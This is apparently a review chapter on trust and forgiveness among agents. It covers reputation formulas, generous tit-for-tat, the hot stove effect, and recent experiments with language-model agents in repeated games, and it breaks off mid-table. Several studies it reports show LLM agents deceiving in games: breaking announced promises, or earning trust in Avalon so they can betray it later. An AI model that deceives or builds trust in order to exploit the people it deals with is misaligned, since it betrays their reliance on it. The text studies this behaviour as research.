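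Because a plain count ignores the order of events, Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which lets a peer's reputation follow changes in its behaviour. Whenever a new outcome arrives, the program multiplies the old totals by this factor before adding the new one. With a factor of 0.9, the latest outcome counts in full, the one before it counts 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. A peer that makes five false reports and then only true ones recovers like this:

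| True reports since the five false ones | Expected reliability, no forgetting | Expected reliability, factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

If the ten true reports came first and the five false ones last, the plain count would still give 0.65, but the version with forgetting would give 0.49.

Whether 0.65 or 0.76 is the better estimate depends on why the false reports stopped. The beta model assumes that a peer's probability of success is fixed, as ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) stress. If B does err at a constant rate, all fifteen reports are equally informative, and forgetting discards useful evidence. If B's operator fixed a bug after the fifth report, the first five are irrelevant, and the ten true ones alone give 0.92. The figure of 0.76 is a compromise for an agent that doesn't know which of these happened.

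Forgetting also has drawbacks. With a factor of 0.9, a peer's score can never rise above about 0.92, even with a perfect record. Old reports lose weight only when new ones arrive, so if the agent stops consulting B after the five false reports, B's score will still be 0.16 a year later.

The formula's starting assumption is also harsh, because it treats a peer that is always wrong as being as likely as one that is always right. Suppose the agent knows that peers of B's kind are right about four times in five, and so starts B's record with eight notional good outcomes and two bad ones. One false report then lowers its trust in B from 0.80 to 0.73, and five in a row lower it to 0.53, compared with 0.14 under the formula's original assumption. An agent that barely reacts to a first error is therefore not necessarily lax, since it may have good reason to expect the peer to do better.

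The method works poorly against a peer that plans ahead. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by praising each other and making honest sales. They note that a good reputation is an asset its owner can cash in. They suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, which makes it harder to gain trust through trivial favours. Their scheme also assumes that nobody can change identity and that reports are independent. Where agents share their records, it weights each report by the reporter's reputation, so an accusation from an agent with no record of its own leaves the target's score unchanged.

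### Forgiving a defection

A score predicts what a peer will do, but a peer may also respond to how the agent treats it. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always gets more by defecting in a single round, but in a repeated game the players can reward and punish each other.

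Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It does badly when players make mistakes. If two players use it and A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns defecting, with an average payoff of 2.5 each instead of 3. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it may leave them both defecting. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a formula for the long-run average payoff, which is 2.25 if accidental defection and accidental cooperation are equally likely, however rare both are.

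The remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers a defection with cooperation with probability q. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit Per Molander with discovering it and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund with rediscovering it in 1992. They set q close to

min{ (2R − S − T) / (R − S), (R − P) / (T − P) }

Here R is the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), T for defecting against a cooperator (5), and S for cooperating against a defector (0).

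The two fractions are the forgiveness rates above which two ways of cheating beat steady cooperation. A peer that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 in the first round. In the next it gets 3 if the agent forgives it and 0 if not, so its expected total is 5 + 3q. Cooperating in both rounds would give it 6, so defecting once is better only if q is above one third. A peer that always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, which on average beats a steady 3 only if q is above one half. The agent has to stay within both limits, so it can safely forgive one defection in three. When two players do this, a single mistake leads on average to two further defections before cooperation resumes.

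Nowak and Sigmund found this strategy by simulation. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, the simulation started with equal shares of 100 strategies, 99 random and one very close to tit-for-tat, and the more successful ones spread. Strategies that nearly always defected took over at first. The near-tit-for-tat strategy then displaced them, and much later a generous strategy, which forgave about a third of defections, displaced everything else. Forgiveness seems to have succeeded only after stricter players had driven out the defectors, which is a reason not to recommend it to an agent surrounded by hostile peers.

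*Evolutionary games on graphs* mentions another forgiving strategy, Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two generous players using strategies from a class it calls "good" always settle into mutual cooperation. Strict tit-for-tat and Grim, which never forgives, do not guarantee this.

The one-in-three limit depends on the payoffs, so it is not a general rule for agents. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 5.5, the limit falls to one in six. The derivation assumes that the game has no foreseeable end and that future rounds matter as much as the present one. It also assumes that forgiveness matters only for its effect on deterrence. Punishment will not improve a peer that fails because it is incompetent, and an agent would do better to estimate the peer's error rate and plan around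 it.

Tit-for-tat and its generous version both respond only to the last round. A longer memory might help a player tell an accident from a habit. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, tested this on 368 students in Beijing. The students played 150 rounds in groups of eight, with a new anonymous partner drawn from the group each round. Before each choice, the screen showed what the two players had done in their most recent meetings with each other, from zero to four meetings depending on the session. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the formula above would allow a player to forgive one defection in two.

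When students saw no history, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 10%. When they saw some, it recovered after an early dip. In the second half of the game, students who saw two past meetings cooperated most, at around 60%. This was significantly higher than for students who saw none or four, but the experiment does not show that two is better than one or three.

Ma and colleagues explain the decline by noting that one more remembered defection reduced cooperation more than one more remembered act of cooperation increased it. Longer memory also helped in one way, because students who saw a longer unbroken run of cooperation were less likely to break it. In the model they fitted to these results, a player whose partner has a clean record cooperates with probability 0.91 when it remembers two meetings and 0.99 when it remembers four. If the partner defected in half the remembered meetings,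 the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.76. The model has two adjustable numbers and only four cooperation rates to match, so its close fit is not strong evidence for the explanation.

Students who had seen only mutual defection were also slower to try cooperating again if they could see more than one past meeting. This may not be an overreaction, because four defections in a row are better evidence of a hostile partner than one. The results can be compared with how language models behave in repeated games, though some models see far longer histories. Because the experiment only describes what people do, it doesn't establish how much a model should remember.

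### When distrust cuts off the evidence

The methods so far assume that evidence about a peer keeps arriving, but often it arrives only if the agent keeps dealing with that peer. An agent that stops consulting B after one wrong answer will never see B's later right answers, so if its low opinion was a mistake, nothing will correct it. An agent that thinks too highly of B will keep consulting B and soon discover the mistake. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the hot stove effect. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of people who return to restaurants they like and avoid those that served them a bad meal, even though the restaurant may just have had one bad night.

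An agent that drops peers at their first error will eventually drop every peer that errs, and it can lose even reliable ones quickly. If peer B is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that the agent drops it within five consultations is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Within ten consultations, the chance is 89%. A peer that is right 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of being dropped within twenty.

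If the agent waits for a second error before dropping a peer, its chance of losing the 80% peer within five consultations falls from 0.67 to 0.26. It still drops a peer that is right only half the time with probability 0.81, but it gets more bad answers from that peer first. Denrell and March describe a general form of this trade-off, in which learning that is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered is less biased against options that started badly, but also keeps the learner with bad options for longer.

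The bias remains even if an agent keeps consulting a distrusted peer, but less often. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a learner that samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. The option's true average is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Although the learner averages its samples correctly, its final average is −0.141 in expectation and is negative 58.7% of the time. The first two samples are two of twelve after a good start but two of three after a bad one, so later evidence does more to correct a good first impression than a bad one.

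The same thing happens with answers from a peer. An agent might ask B two questions, then ten more if both answers were right and one more otherwise. If B is right 80% of the time, B's accuracy in the agent's records will average about 74%.

More sophisticated updating helps only partly. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, which account for how little they have seen, are unbiased when averaged over many learners and many options. But if good impressions lead to more sampling, and both the observations and the learners' starting expectations are normally distributed, more than half of the learners still end up rating an option below the average they expected at the start. Among many agents that each keep their own records, most could therefore rate a typical peer as below average, and a majority vote would confirm that rating. Denrell suggests that such sampling may help explain why people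 underestimate how trustworthy others are.

The trap depends on the agent learning only from the peers it relies on. If it can see B's answers to other agents, or occasionally ask B a question and check the reply without acting on it, it keeps getting evidence about B. Some systems for choosing among peers encourage this by adding a bonus for those the agent has rarely tried. Denrell also notes that the bias fades as the learner makes more observations, provided it does not stop altogether.

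An agent that wrongly stops asking B loses almost nothing if ten other peers are as good and as easy to ask. But if B is the only peer that knows the law, the agent loses every legal answer B could have given. Whether to give B another chance therefore depends on what B could offer and how much harm another error would do, as well as on B's score. An occasional test question risks little, while trusting B with a shared file again could do great damage.

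## Long histories and retaliation in repeated games

Early experiments suggested that language models could be very unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), models played short repeated games against one another, simple scripted strategies and people. According to the 2023 preprint, GPT-4 never cooperated again in the prisoner's dilemma after the other player defected, even if it was only once. When the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating from the third round.

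GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. The behaviour also wasn't clearly an overreaction, because the games had a known length, and defection can be the best choice in such games, as the preprint notes. A player can safely defect in the last round because the other player has no later round in which to punish it. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

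Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, put a similar question to newer models. They described the outcome of the previous round and asked for the next move, 50 times for each possible outcome, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. From their figures one can work out how each model would treat a peer that defects once and otherwise always cooperates:

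| Model | Cooperates right after the peer's defection | Cooperates after defecting on a cooperating peer | Expected number of retaliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | No end |

Gemini's prompt included only the previous round, though its long run of defections would look like a grudge to the peer. After Gemini's first retaliation, the prompt no longer showed the peer's defection, only that Gemini had defected and got 5 points. Repeating a move that scored well is a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, and it requires no memory of a wrong. Claude's strategy of retaliating once and then returning to cooperation won 12 of 15 tournaments when Pal and colleagues played the five models' strategies against each other.

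With two past rounds in the prompt, four of the five models cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, whatever had happened before it. Only Claude still defected if the peer had exploited it two rounds earlier. Claude would seldom meet that sequence in actual play, because it retaliates immediately. Pal and colleagues also ran ten-round games with the full history visible. Every model cooperated throughout, except that GPT-5 defected in the last round when it knew the game's length, so no model had an earlier defection to forgive. Instructions made much more difference. When the prompt included an instruction to get more points than the other agent, four of the five models always defected.

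### What happens when agents see more of the past

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested much longer memories. They had seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds. The history length, the number of past rounds the agents could see, was 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. Each combination ran three times, and all the players in a game were copies of one model. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that another round would follow with 99% probability, and asked them to maximise their total long-run payoff and to write out their reasoning before choosing.

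One game was the prisoner's dilemma. Another was the trust game, which resembles it but has different payoffs for the two roles. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute a point to a pool, which the program multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among them. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and claiming 5 counts as cooperating. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2.

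Cooperation fell as the history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of the results were:

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
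| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 16 of the 18 declining settings, cooperation was more than ten percentage points lower with 80 visible rounds than with two. The other two settings used Mistral-7B, which cooperated little in those games at any history length. Gemma's average payoff in the trust game also fell, from 8.59 to 5.19 points a round. Steady cooperation would have earned 10.

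Agents with no history usually cooperated even less. In the public goods and trust games, agents that saw no past rounds cooperated less than 15% of the time in 13 of 14 settings. The declining models mostly cooperated best when they saw one to five past rounds, which roughly matches Ma and colleagues' finding that students cooperated most when they saw two past meetings.

Individual games could turn out very differently from the average. With 40 past rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the traveller's dilemma averaged 34.2%, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points. One run of nearly complete cooperation and two with almost none would produce figures like these. Liu and colleagues think that a chance defection early on provokes retaliation, and that a long window then keeps both visible for many rounds.

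The paper calls the ten other settings immune, which slightly overstates the evidence. Five of them are in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents cooperated at or very near 100% of the time whenever they could see at least one past round. Their long histories contained almost no defections, so these games barely tested whether the agents would forgive one. Qwen's results in the public goods game are more informative because its cooperation rate stayed at around 98% even though some players defected. In one game, a Qwen agent that had just seen a defection wrote that cooperating again could signal to the defector that cooperation was possible.

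All seven models are open, several are small, and stronger models existed when the study came out in May 2026. The agents played only against copies of themselves, which may also matter because two agents with the same habits can get stuck in the same harmful pattern. They also saw every round in their context window. In a system that retrieves memories selectively, such as Generative Agents, an old defection would have to outrank other memories before it could affect a choice. The decline might therefore be weaker there, or stronger if retrieval favours bad events.

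### Why cooperation falls

The most useful test of the cause replaced the history but kept its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues showed five of the models 80 rounds, of which only the latest few were real. In all the others, which were invented, both players had cooperated. The table compares this with the results for real histories of 80 and two rounds:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
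|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

The amount of text was the same in the first and last columns, so length alone cannot explain the decline. All five models also cooperated more when they saw 78 invented rounds of cooperation than when they saw only the two real rounds. A long history seems to strengthen whatever pattern it contains. The increase in cooperation shrank as the share of real rounds grew, and with 40 real rounds Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate was back down to 11.6%.

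This comes close to the swap test, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's belief about the peer. The invented rounds changed the agent's own past moves as well as the peer's, so the agent may have been continuing its own pattern. Both players also seem to have received the improved history, so each then had real cooperation from the other to respond to. Measuring how much the peer's record matters would require changing only the peer's moves, and only in one agent's history.

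Liu and colleagues also paired agents with unequal memories. In the trust game, the agent that saw 80 rounds cooperated less than a copy of the same model that saw two. The gap ranged from 10 percentage points for Mistral-7B to 28 for Llama-4-Scout. Liu and colleagues call the two kinds of agent grudge-holders and forgivers, but the names refer only to how many rounds each could see. Player 1 always had the short memory, and the payoffs depend on the role, so the experiment needs repeating with the roles reversed.

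In the three-player public goods game, adding players with long memories affected the models differently. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 47.4% when all three players had short memories to 28.2% when one had a long memory and 15.9% when two did. Llama-4-Scout's rose from 82.6% to 88.7% and then 90.1%, and dropped to 45.8% only when all three had long memories. Some of this may be chance, since three runs are evidently too few for a precise estimate. For three GPT-OSS-20B players that all see 80 rounds, Liu and colleagues report average cooperation of 5.2% in the main experiment and 21.2% in this one.

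For some clues about what changed, Liu and colleagues counted words in more than 378,000 samples of the agents' written reasoning, using a list of threatening words, such as "betray", "punish" and "suspicious", and a list of cooperative words, such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive". As histories grew from two to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's use of threatening words fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand, while its use of cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3. In the other four models with reported counts, threatening words changed by no more than 7%, and cooperative words fell by between 7% and 36%.

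The lists are crude, since the threatening one includes "defect", "risk" and "deviate", which an agent might need to describe the game, and the cooperative one includes "optimal" and "tit-for-tat". An agent that has stopped cooperating also has less reason to write about cooperation, so the missing words could be a result of the decline. A second count compared forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", with terms about risk and past patterns. With 80 rounds visible, the forward-looking share averaged 0.50 in the stable settings and 0.34 in the declining ones. But this count includes "consistently" as a sign of defensive reasoning, and a cooperating Llama-4-Scout agent used it to describe 80 rounds of unbroken cooperation.

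To test whether forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of such reasoning, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, cooperation then rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveller's dilemma. The cooperative move has a different label in the traveller's dilemma, so the model had not just learned to repeat a label.

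The trained model may still have learned to cooperate more than to think ahead. Liu and colleagues selected the examples by their reasoning and not by the move, but 98% of texts with this style of reasoning ended in cooperation. They did not train a comparison model on cooperative examples with a different style of reasoning, which would have helped separate the two explanations. The near-perfect scores between copies also do not show that the trained model judges well whom to forgive. A model that cooperates with everybody would get the same scores, even though any defector could exploit it.

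Cooperation often declined more when the models wrote out their reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, the largest gap was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned in writing and 100% of the time when the prompt asked only for a move. Across all 28 settings with 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. Both GPT-OSS models cooperated less as the visible history grew, with or without written reasoning. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 90.6% with two visible rounds to 1.6% with 80.

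A model that cooperates often without reasoning may be giving the same answer whatever it sees, rather than forgiving. At every history length but one, Gemma almost always cooperated in the traveller's dilemma and never cooperated in the public goods game. The exception was at three visible rounds, where its cooperation in the public goods game was 79.2%, close to the 71.0% it reached with reasoning. Several other models also have odd results at three rounds that resemble their results with reasoning, so that set of runs may contain an error. Such an error would not affect the comparison at 80 rounds.

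### Whether to call it suspicion

Suspicion is an unconfirmed judgement that another agent may be hostile, deceptive or wrong. If an agent can see 80 rounds of a peer's defections, its expectation that the peer will defect again is too well supported to be called suspicion. The word counts don't suggest growing suspicion either. In round 256 of a trust game, a Gemma agent that could see 80 rounds wrote that the other player kept defecting and that it would continue to mirror this. It made no accusation and didn't speculate about motives. In another game, where Gemma could see only two rounds, it responded to a recent defection by switching to cooperation to break the pattern.

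"Retaliation" describes the first few defections better than the later ones. By round 256, the players are stuck in mutual defection, and each defects because that is the best reply to what the other will probably do next, not to punish it. The long record gives them no reason to expect cooperation.

Agents stuck in mutual defection can still lose many points by not trying to restore cooperation. In this study's prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defecting peer gets 0 points instead of 100, so each failed attempt loses it 100 points. Mutual cooperation would give it 200 points a round instead of 100. Each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, so the agent can expect 99 more rounds, and restoring cooperation for all of them would gain it about 9,900 points. An attempt would therefore be worth making even with only a 2% chance of restoring cooperation for good.

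So an agent can predict its peer correctly and still be wrong to stop trying to cooperate with it. The error resembles the hot stove effect, because an agent that never offers to cooperate never learns how its peer would have responded. A player using generous tit-for-tat would eventually escape the deadlock.

### Erasing the record of defections

Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting a long record of defections restores cooperation, and concluded in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* that it doesn't. They had GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash each play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that always defected.

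At round 14, Monoli and colleagues altered the history in three of four conditions. They removed the opponent's defections in one, and left only the latest three or seven rounds in the others. The fourth was a control, in which they changed nothing. The cooperation rates were:

| Condition | Rounds 0–13 | Rounds 14–19 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.36 |
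| Defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.06 |
| Latest three rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.37 |
| Latest seven rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.04 |

Monoli and colleagues' results do not establish their claim that by round 14 the agents had settled into a pattern of retaliation that persists when its evidence is gone. Removing the defections made no visible difference, since cooperation fell by 5.06 points with them removed and by 5.36 points with nothing changed. The opponent also kept defecting. Against a player that always defects, defecting earns 1 point a round and cooperating earns nothing, so the agents were right not to return to cooperation, whatever they remembered. Shortening the history could not have changed much either, because the opponent defected in all of the latest three rounds, just as it had in the earlier ones.

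Most of the decline in cooperation among agents with memory comes from counting round 0 in the earlier period. All these agents cooperated in that round, before the opponent had made a move. Their cooperation averaged 16.8% over rounds 0 to 13 and about 9.2% afterwards, but leaving out round 0 lowers the earlier average to about 10.4%.

In half of the runs the agents never saw any history, so these runs show how much the results vary by chance. Monoli and colleagues had no recorded defections to remove in these runs, but cooperation still fell by 5.95 points in the removal condition, compared with 0.69 points in the control. This chance difference of 5.26 points is much larger than the 0.3-point difference between the same two conditions in the study as a whole.

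Half of the agents also wrote reflections during the game, and these stayed in the prompt after round 14. An agent whose record no longer contained any defections could still read its own earlier conclusion that the opponent always defected. If it then defected, it was acting on a belief that the experimenters had left in its prompt. Monoli and colleagues recognise this and also describe retaliation as "stateless", meaning it depends entirely on the text in the context window. That agrees with how language models work, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that retaliation continues after the evidence for it is gone.

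They report that cooperation fell by 8.26 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.65 points among those that did not, and take this to mean that reflections prevent recovery. However, the gap was similar in the control (7.84 points against 2.88), where agents had no erased history to recover from. A test for a lasting grudge would need the opponent to start cooperating at round 14. It could then compare agents that still have the record of the opponent's earlier defections with agents that have lost the record, the reflections or both.

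The experiment does show how quickly agents respond to a defection they can see. In the control, agents with memory cooperated 100% of the time in round 0 and 4% of the time in round 1. GPT-4 reacted just as sharply in Akata and colleagues' games, but in this experiment the opponent never gave the agents a reason to reconsider.

### Retaliating too little

Other models have the opposite problem. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had small open models play 30-round games against programs designed either to sustain cooperation or to exploit it. Models trained to follow instructions often kept cooperating with the exploitative programs. Models trained to reason at length tended to choose the highest immediate payoff, which also undermined cooperation. A short reminder to maximise the total payoff across all rounds made several of these reasoning models respond more to the opponent's behaviour.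 Such a reminder is not a general remedy, because the prompt in Liu and colleagues' study already included one.

Keeping notes on untrustworthy peers doesn't always prevent exploitation either. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five over ten rounds. These are among the newest models in the studies discussed here, none of which includes a model released in the second half of 2026. In each round, every agent privately planned a move, publicly announced one and then made its actual choice. Afterwards it saw what the others had announced and done, gave each a trust score from 1 to 5 and wrote a short comment. The program added these scores and comments to the prompt for the next round's plan.

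The largest losses came in the diner's dilemma, in which five agents each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Each gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any single agent does better by ordering the expensive meal. A lone Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the lone Llama agent averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

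Shi and colleagues think the models interpreted announcements differently. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, as if the announcements were binding, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. Hearing more announcements lowered Llama's scores. When it spoke last, its average fell to 0.23 points among GPT agents and to −0.10 among Claude agents.

The payoffs give an estimate of how often Llama made this mistake. All five agents split the bill equally, so in any round an expensive order earns 5 points more than a cheap one. Dividing the average payoff gap by 5 gives the difference in how often the agents ordered the cheap meal. The averages are consistent with a majority that almost never ordered it and a Llama agent that ordered it in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. In all-Llama groups, the figure was close to 100%. Llama therefore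 did not trust blindly in mixed groups, but it still ordered the cheap meal often enough to lose a lot of points.

The way the program used the notes may have contributed to this. It put the trust scores into the prompt for the private plan but not into the prompt for the final choice, which showed the others' latest promises and the agent's own plan and announcement. A warning about a peer could therefore influence the order only if the agent had worked it into the plan. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT and Claude received the same prompts and did not lose out. The payoffs also don't show whether Llama's scores for its peers stayed high or fell without changing what it ordered.

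A record of broken promises can also mislead an agent about which peers are harmful. In groups of five Llama agents, 98.4% of orders differed from what the agents had announced, mostly because they announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, nearly the most a group can achieve. An agent that only counted broken promises would have given its most helpful peers the worst scores.

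Kept promises can mislead in the other direction, because agents can earn trust without cooperating. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, about 90% of the agents in round 0 announced a cheap meal and ordered an expensive one. By round 3, every agent truthfully announced an expensive order and earned 2 points, and the average trust score had risen from about 1.3 to about 4.0. The scores now measured whether a peer did what it announced, so an agent that took a score of 4 to mean the peer would order the cheap meal would have been wrong.

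## Reputations and gossip among agents

In the games described so far, agents judged each other only by what they had seen themselves. In a group, an agent can also learn about a peer from others, so it can be wary of a peer it has never met. An agent's reputation is what members of a group believe about it, based on their own dealings with it or on other agents' reports. Gossip is a report about an agent who is not in the conversation.

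### Reputations in a game of hidden roles

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied reputations that agents form from their own experience of each other. The agents played The Resistance: Avalon. In the five-player version, three players are secretly good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, and one good player, Merlin, knows who they are. For each of up to five missions, a leader proposes a team of two or three players, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure. Good players have to choose success, and one choice of failure makes the mission fail, so good players need to keep evil ones off the teams. Evil wins if three missions fail. Good wins if three succeed, unless an evil player then guesses who Merlin is.

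All the players were GPT-5.1 agents. After each game, the program revealed everybody's role, and each agent wrote a short assessment of its own play and an observation about every other player. Each agent began the next game with its last three self-assessments and all the observations it had accumulated. The players kept their names from game to game, but the program redrew their roles each time.

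Ellawela ran 188 games in four sets. In one set, the same five agents played 50 games in a row with memory. Two matched sets of 60 games each, one with memory and one without, used groups of five to ten players. In the remaining 18 games, Ellawela varied how long the model reasoned before acting.

In the 50-game set, agents described the same player differently depending on the player's role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good, and never after games in which he was evil. The figures were 28 and 1 for Alice, and 16 and 1 for Eve. The word "subtle" was less closely tied to role. Agents applied it to Bob 12 times after good games and 16 times after evil ones, and to Alice 6 times after good games and 3 times after evil ones. Agents wrote these descriptions after learning the roles, so they may have been explaining each player's behaviour in hindsight.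 An experimenter would have to collect descriptions before the roles were revealed to find out whether agents could tell good players from evil ones during play.

The agents also brought up past games when arguing about teams. Ellawela found 105 such references in the 50 games, or about two per game. In game 3, for example, Bob favoured Alice and Diana for the first team because both tended to play straightforwardly early on. Ellawela searched for phrases such as "last game", "usually" and "tends to", so the count may include a few general remarks about how people play Avalon.

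### Whether a good reputation won places on teams

To measure reputation, Ellawela counted the positive words, such as "trustworthy" and "reliable", that agents had used about each player by game 20. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. Over the remaining games, the two best-regarded players, Alice and Diana, together got 150 places on approved teams, 45.6% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The difference was 38% when leaders' picks of themselves were excluded.

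This is a correlation among four players that all ran on the same model, and reputation may not have caused it. The players differed only in their names, their positions in the game and what had happened to them so far. The prompt for choosing a team listed the players, and a leader that tends to pick names near the top would favour some players from the first game onwards. Those players would then be discussed more and keep getting more places on teams, even if no agent consulted the old observations. Luck with roles could also matter, because Merlin would have steered teams towards Alice and Diana if they happened to be good more often in the later games.

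Swapping the stored observations about Alice and Eve after game 20 would distinguish between these explanations. Jung and colleagues include an intervention of this kind in SODE. An agent plays one round with a stranger, and the researchers vary whether the stranger's public score and short history are good, middling or bad.

If the agents in Avalon did pick teammates by reputation, they were often making a mistake. The program redraws the roles each game, so a player's past allegiance is no evidence of their current one. A good player with no other information should give each of the other four an even chance of being evil, since two of them are. Remembering how Bob behaves when evil might help an agent recognise the same behaviour later in the game, but a good impression of Bob is no reason to put him on the first team.

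In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", and Eve suggested trying Bob and Charlie instead of another trusted pair. The advice was sound, but Bob and Eve had the lowest counts of positive words, so they stood to gain places if the others followed it, and either of them could have been evil at the time.

The matched sets give a rough idea of whether memory helped the good side. Evil won 40 of the 60 games with memory and 48 of the 60 without. The difference of 13 percentage points has a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be chance. Half of it comes from the nine-player games, in which evil won five out of ten with memory and nine out of ten without. In the five-player version, which supplied all the reputation results, evil won six out of ten either way. Any benefit might also have come from the agents' notes on their own play, which the games without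 memory lacked too.

A good record can also mislead other agents within a single game. An evil player may let early missions succeed so that the others trust it with a later one. This happened in 27 of the 76 five-player games in which the model reasoned only briefly, and in 9 of the 12 in which it reasoned for longer. The second sample is small, but the difference suggests that more capable agents may be better at earning trust in order to exploit it.

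### How agents pass reputations on

In Avalon, each agent kept its observations to itself between games. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, added gossip. They built RepuNet, a system in which agents rate each other, talk about each other and choose whom to deal with. When agent A has just dealt with agent B, the process runs as follows:

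1. A updates B's reputation, which consists of a short description and a score from −1 to 1, using its previous opinion and what has just happened. It also updates a record of how it thinks others see A itself.
2. A decides whether to keep B as a possible future partner.
3. A decides whether to gossip about B and, if so, picks a listener, C.
4. C summarises what A said and rates its credibility on a five-point scale. The rating takes into account A's own reputation and how much of the gossip C heard earlier seemed unreliable.
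5. C updates its opinion of B. If C already has a tie to B, it decides whether to cut it. Gossip can't create a new tie, because C has to meet B first.

The beta model does this kind of updating with a formula, but in RepuNet the language model makes every judgement in response to a prompt.

Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The prompts described half of them as self-interested and half as altruistic. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and played an investment game in which one agent promised another a share of the proceeds. The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

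| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
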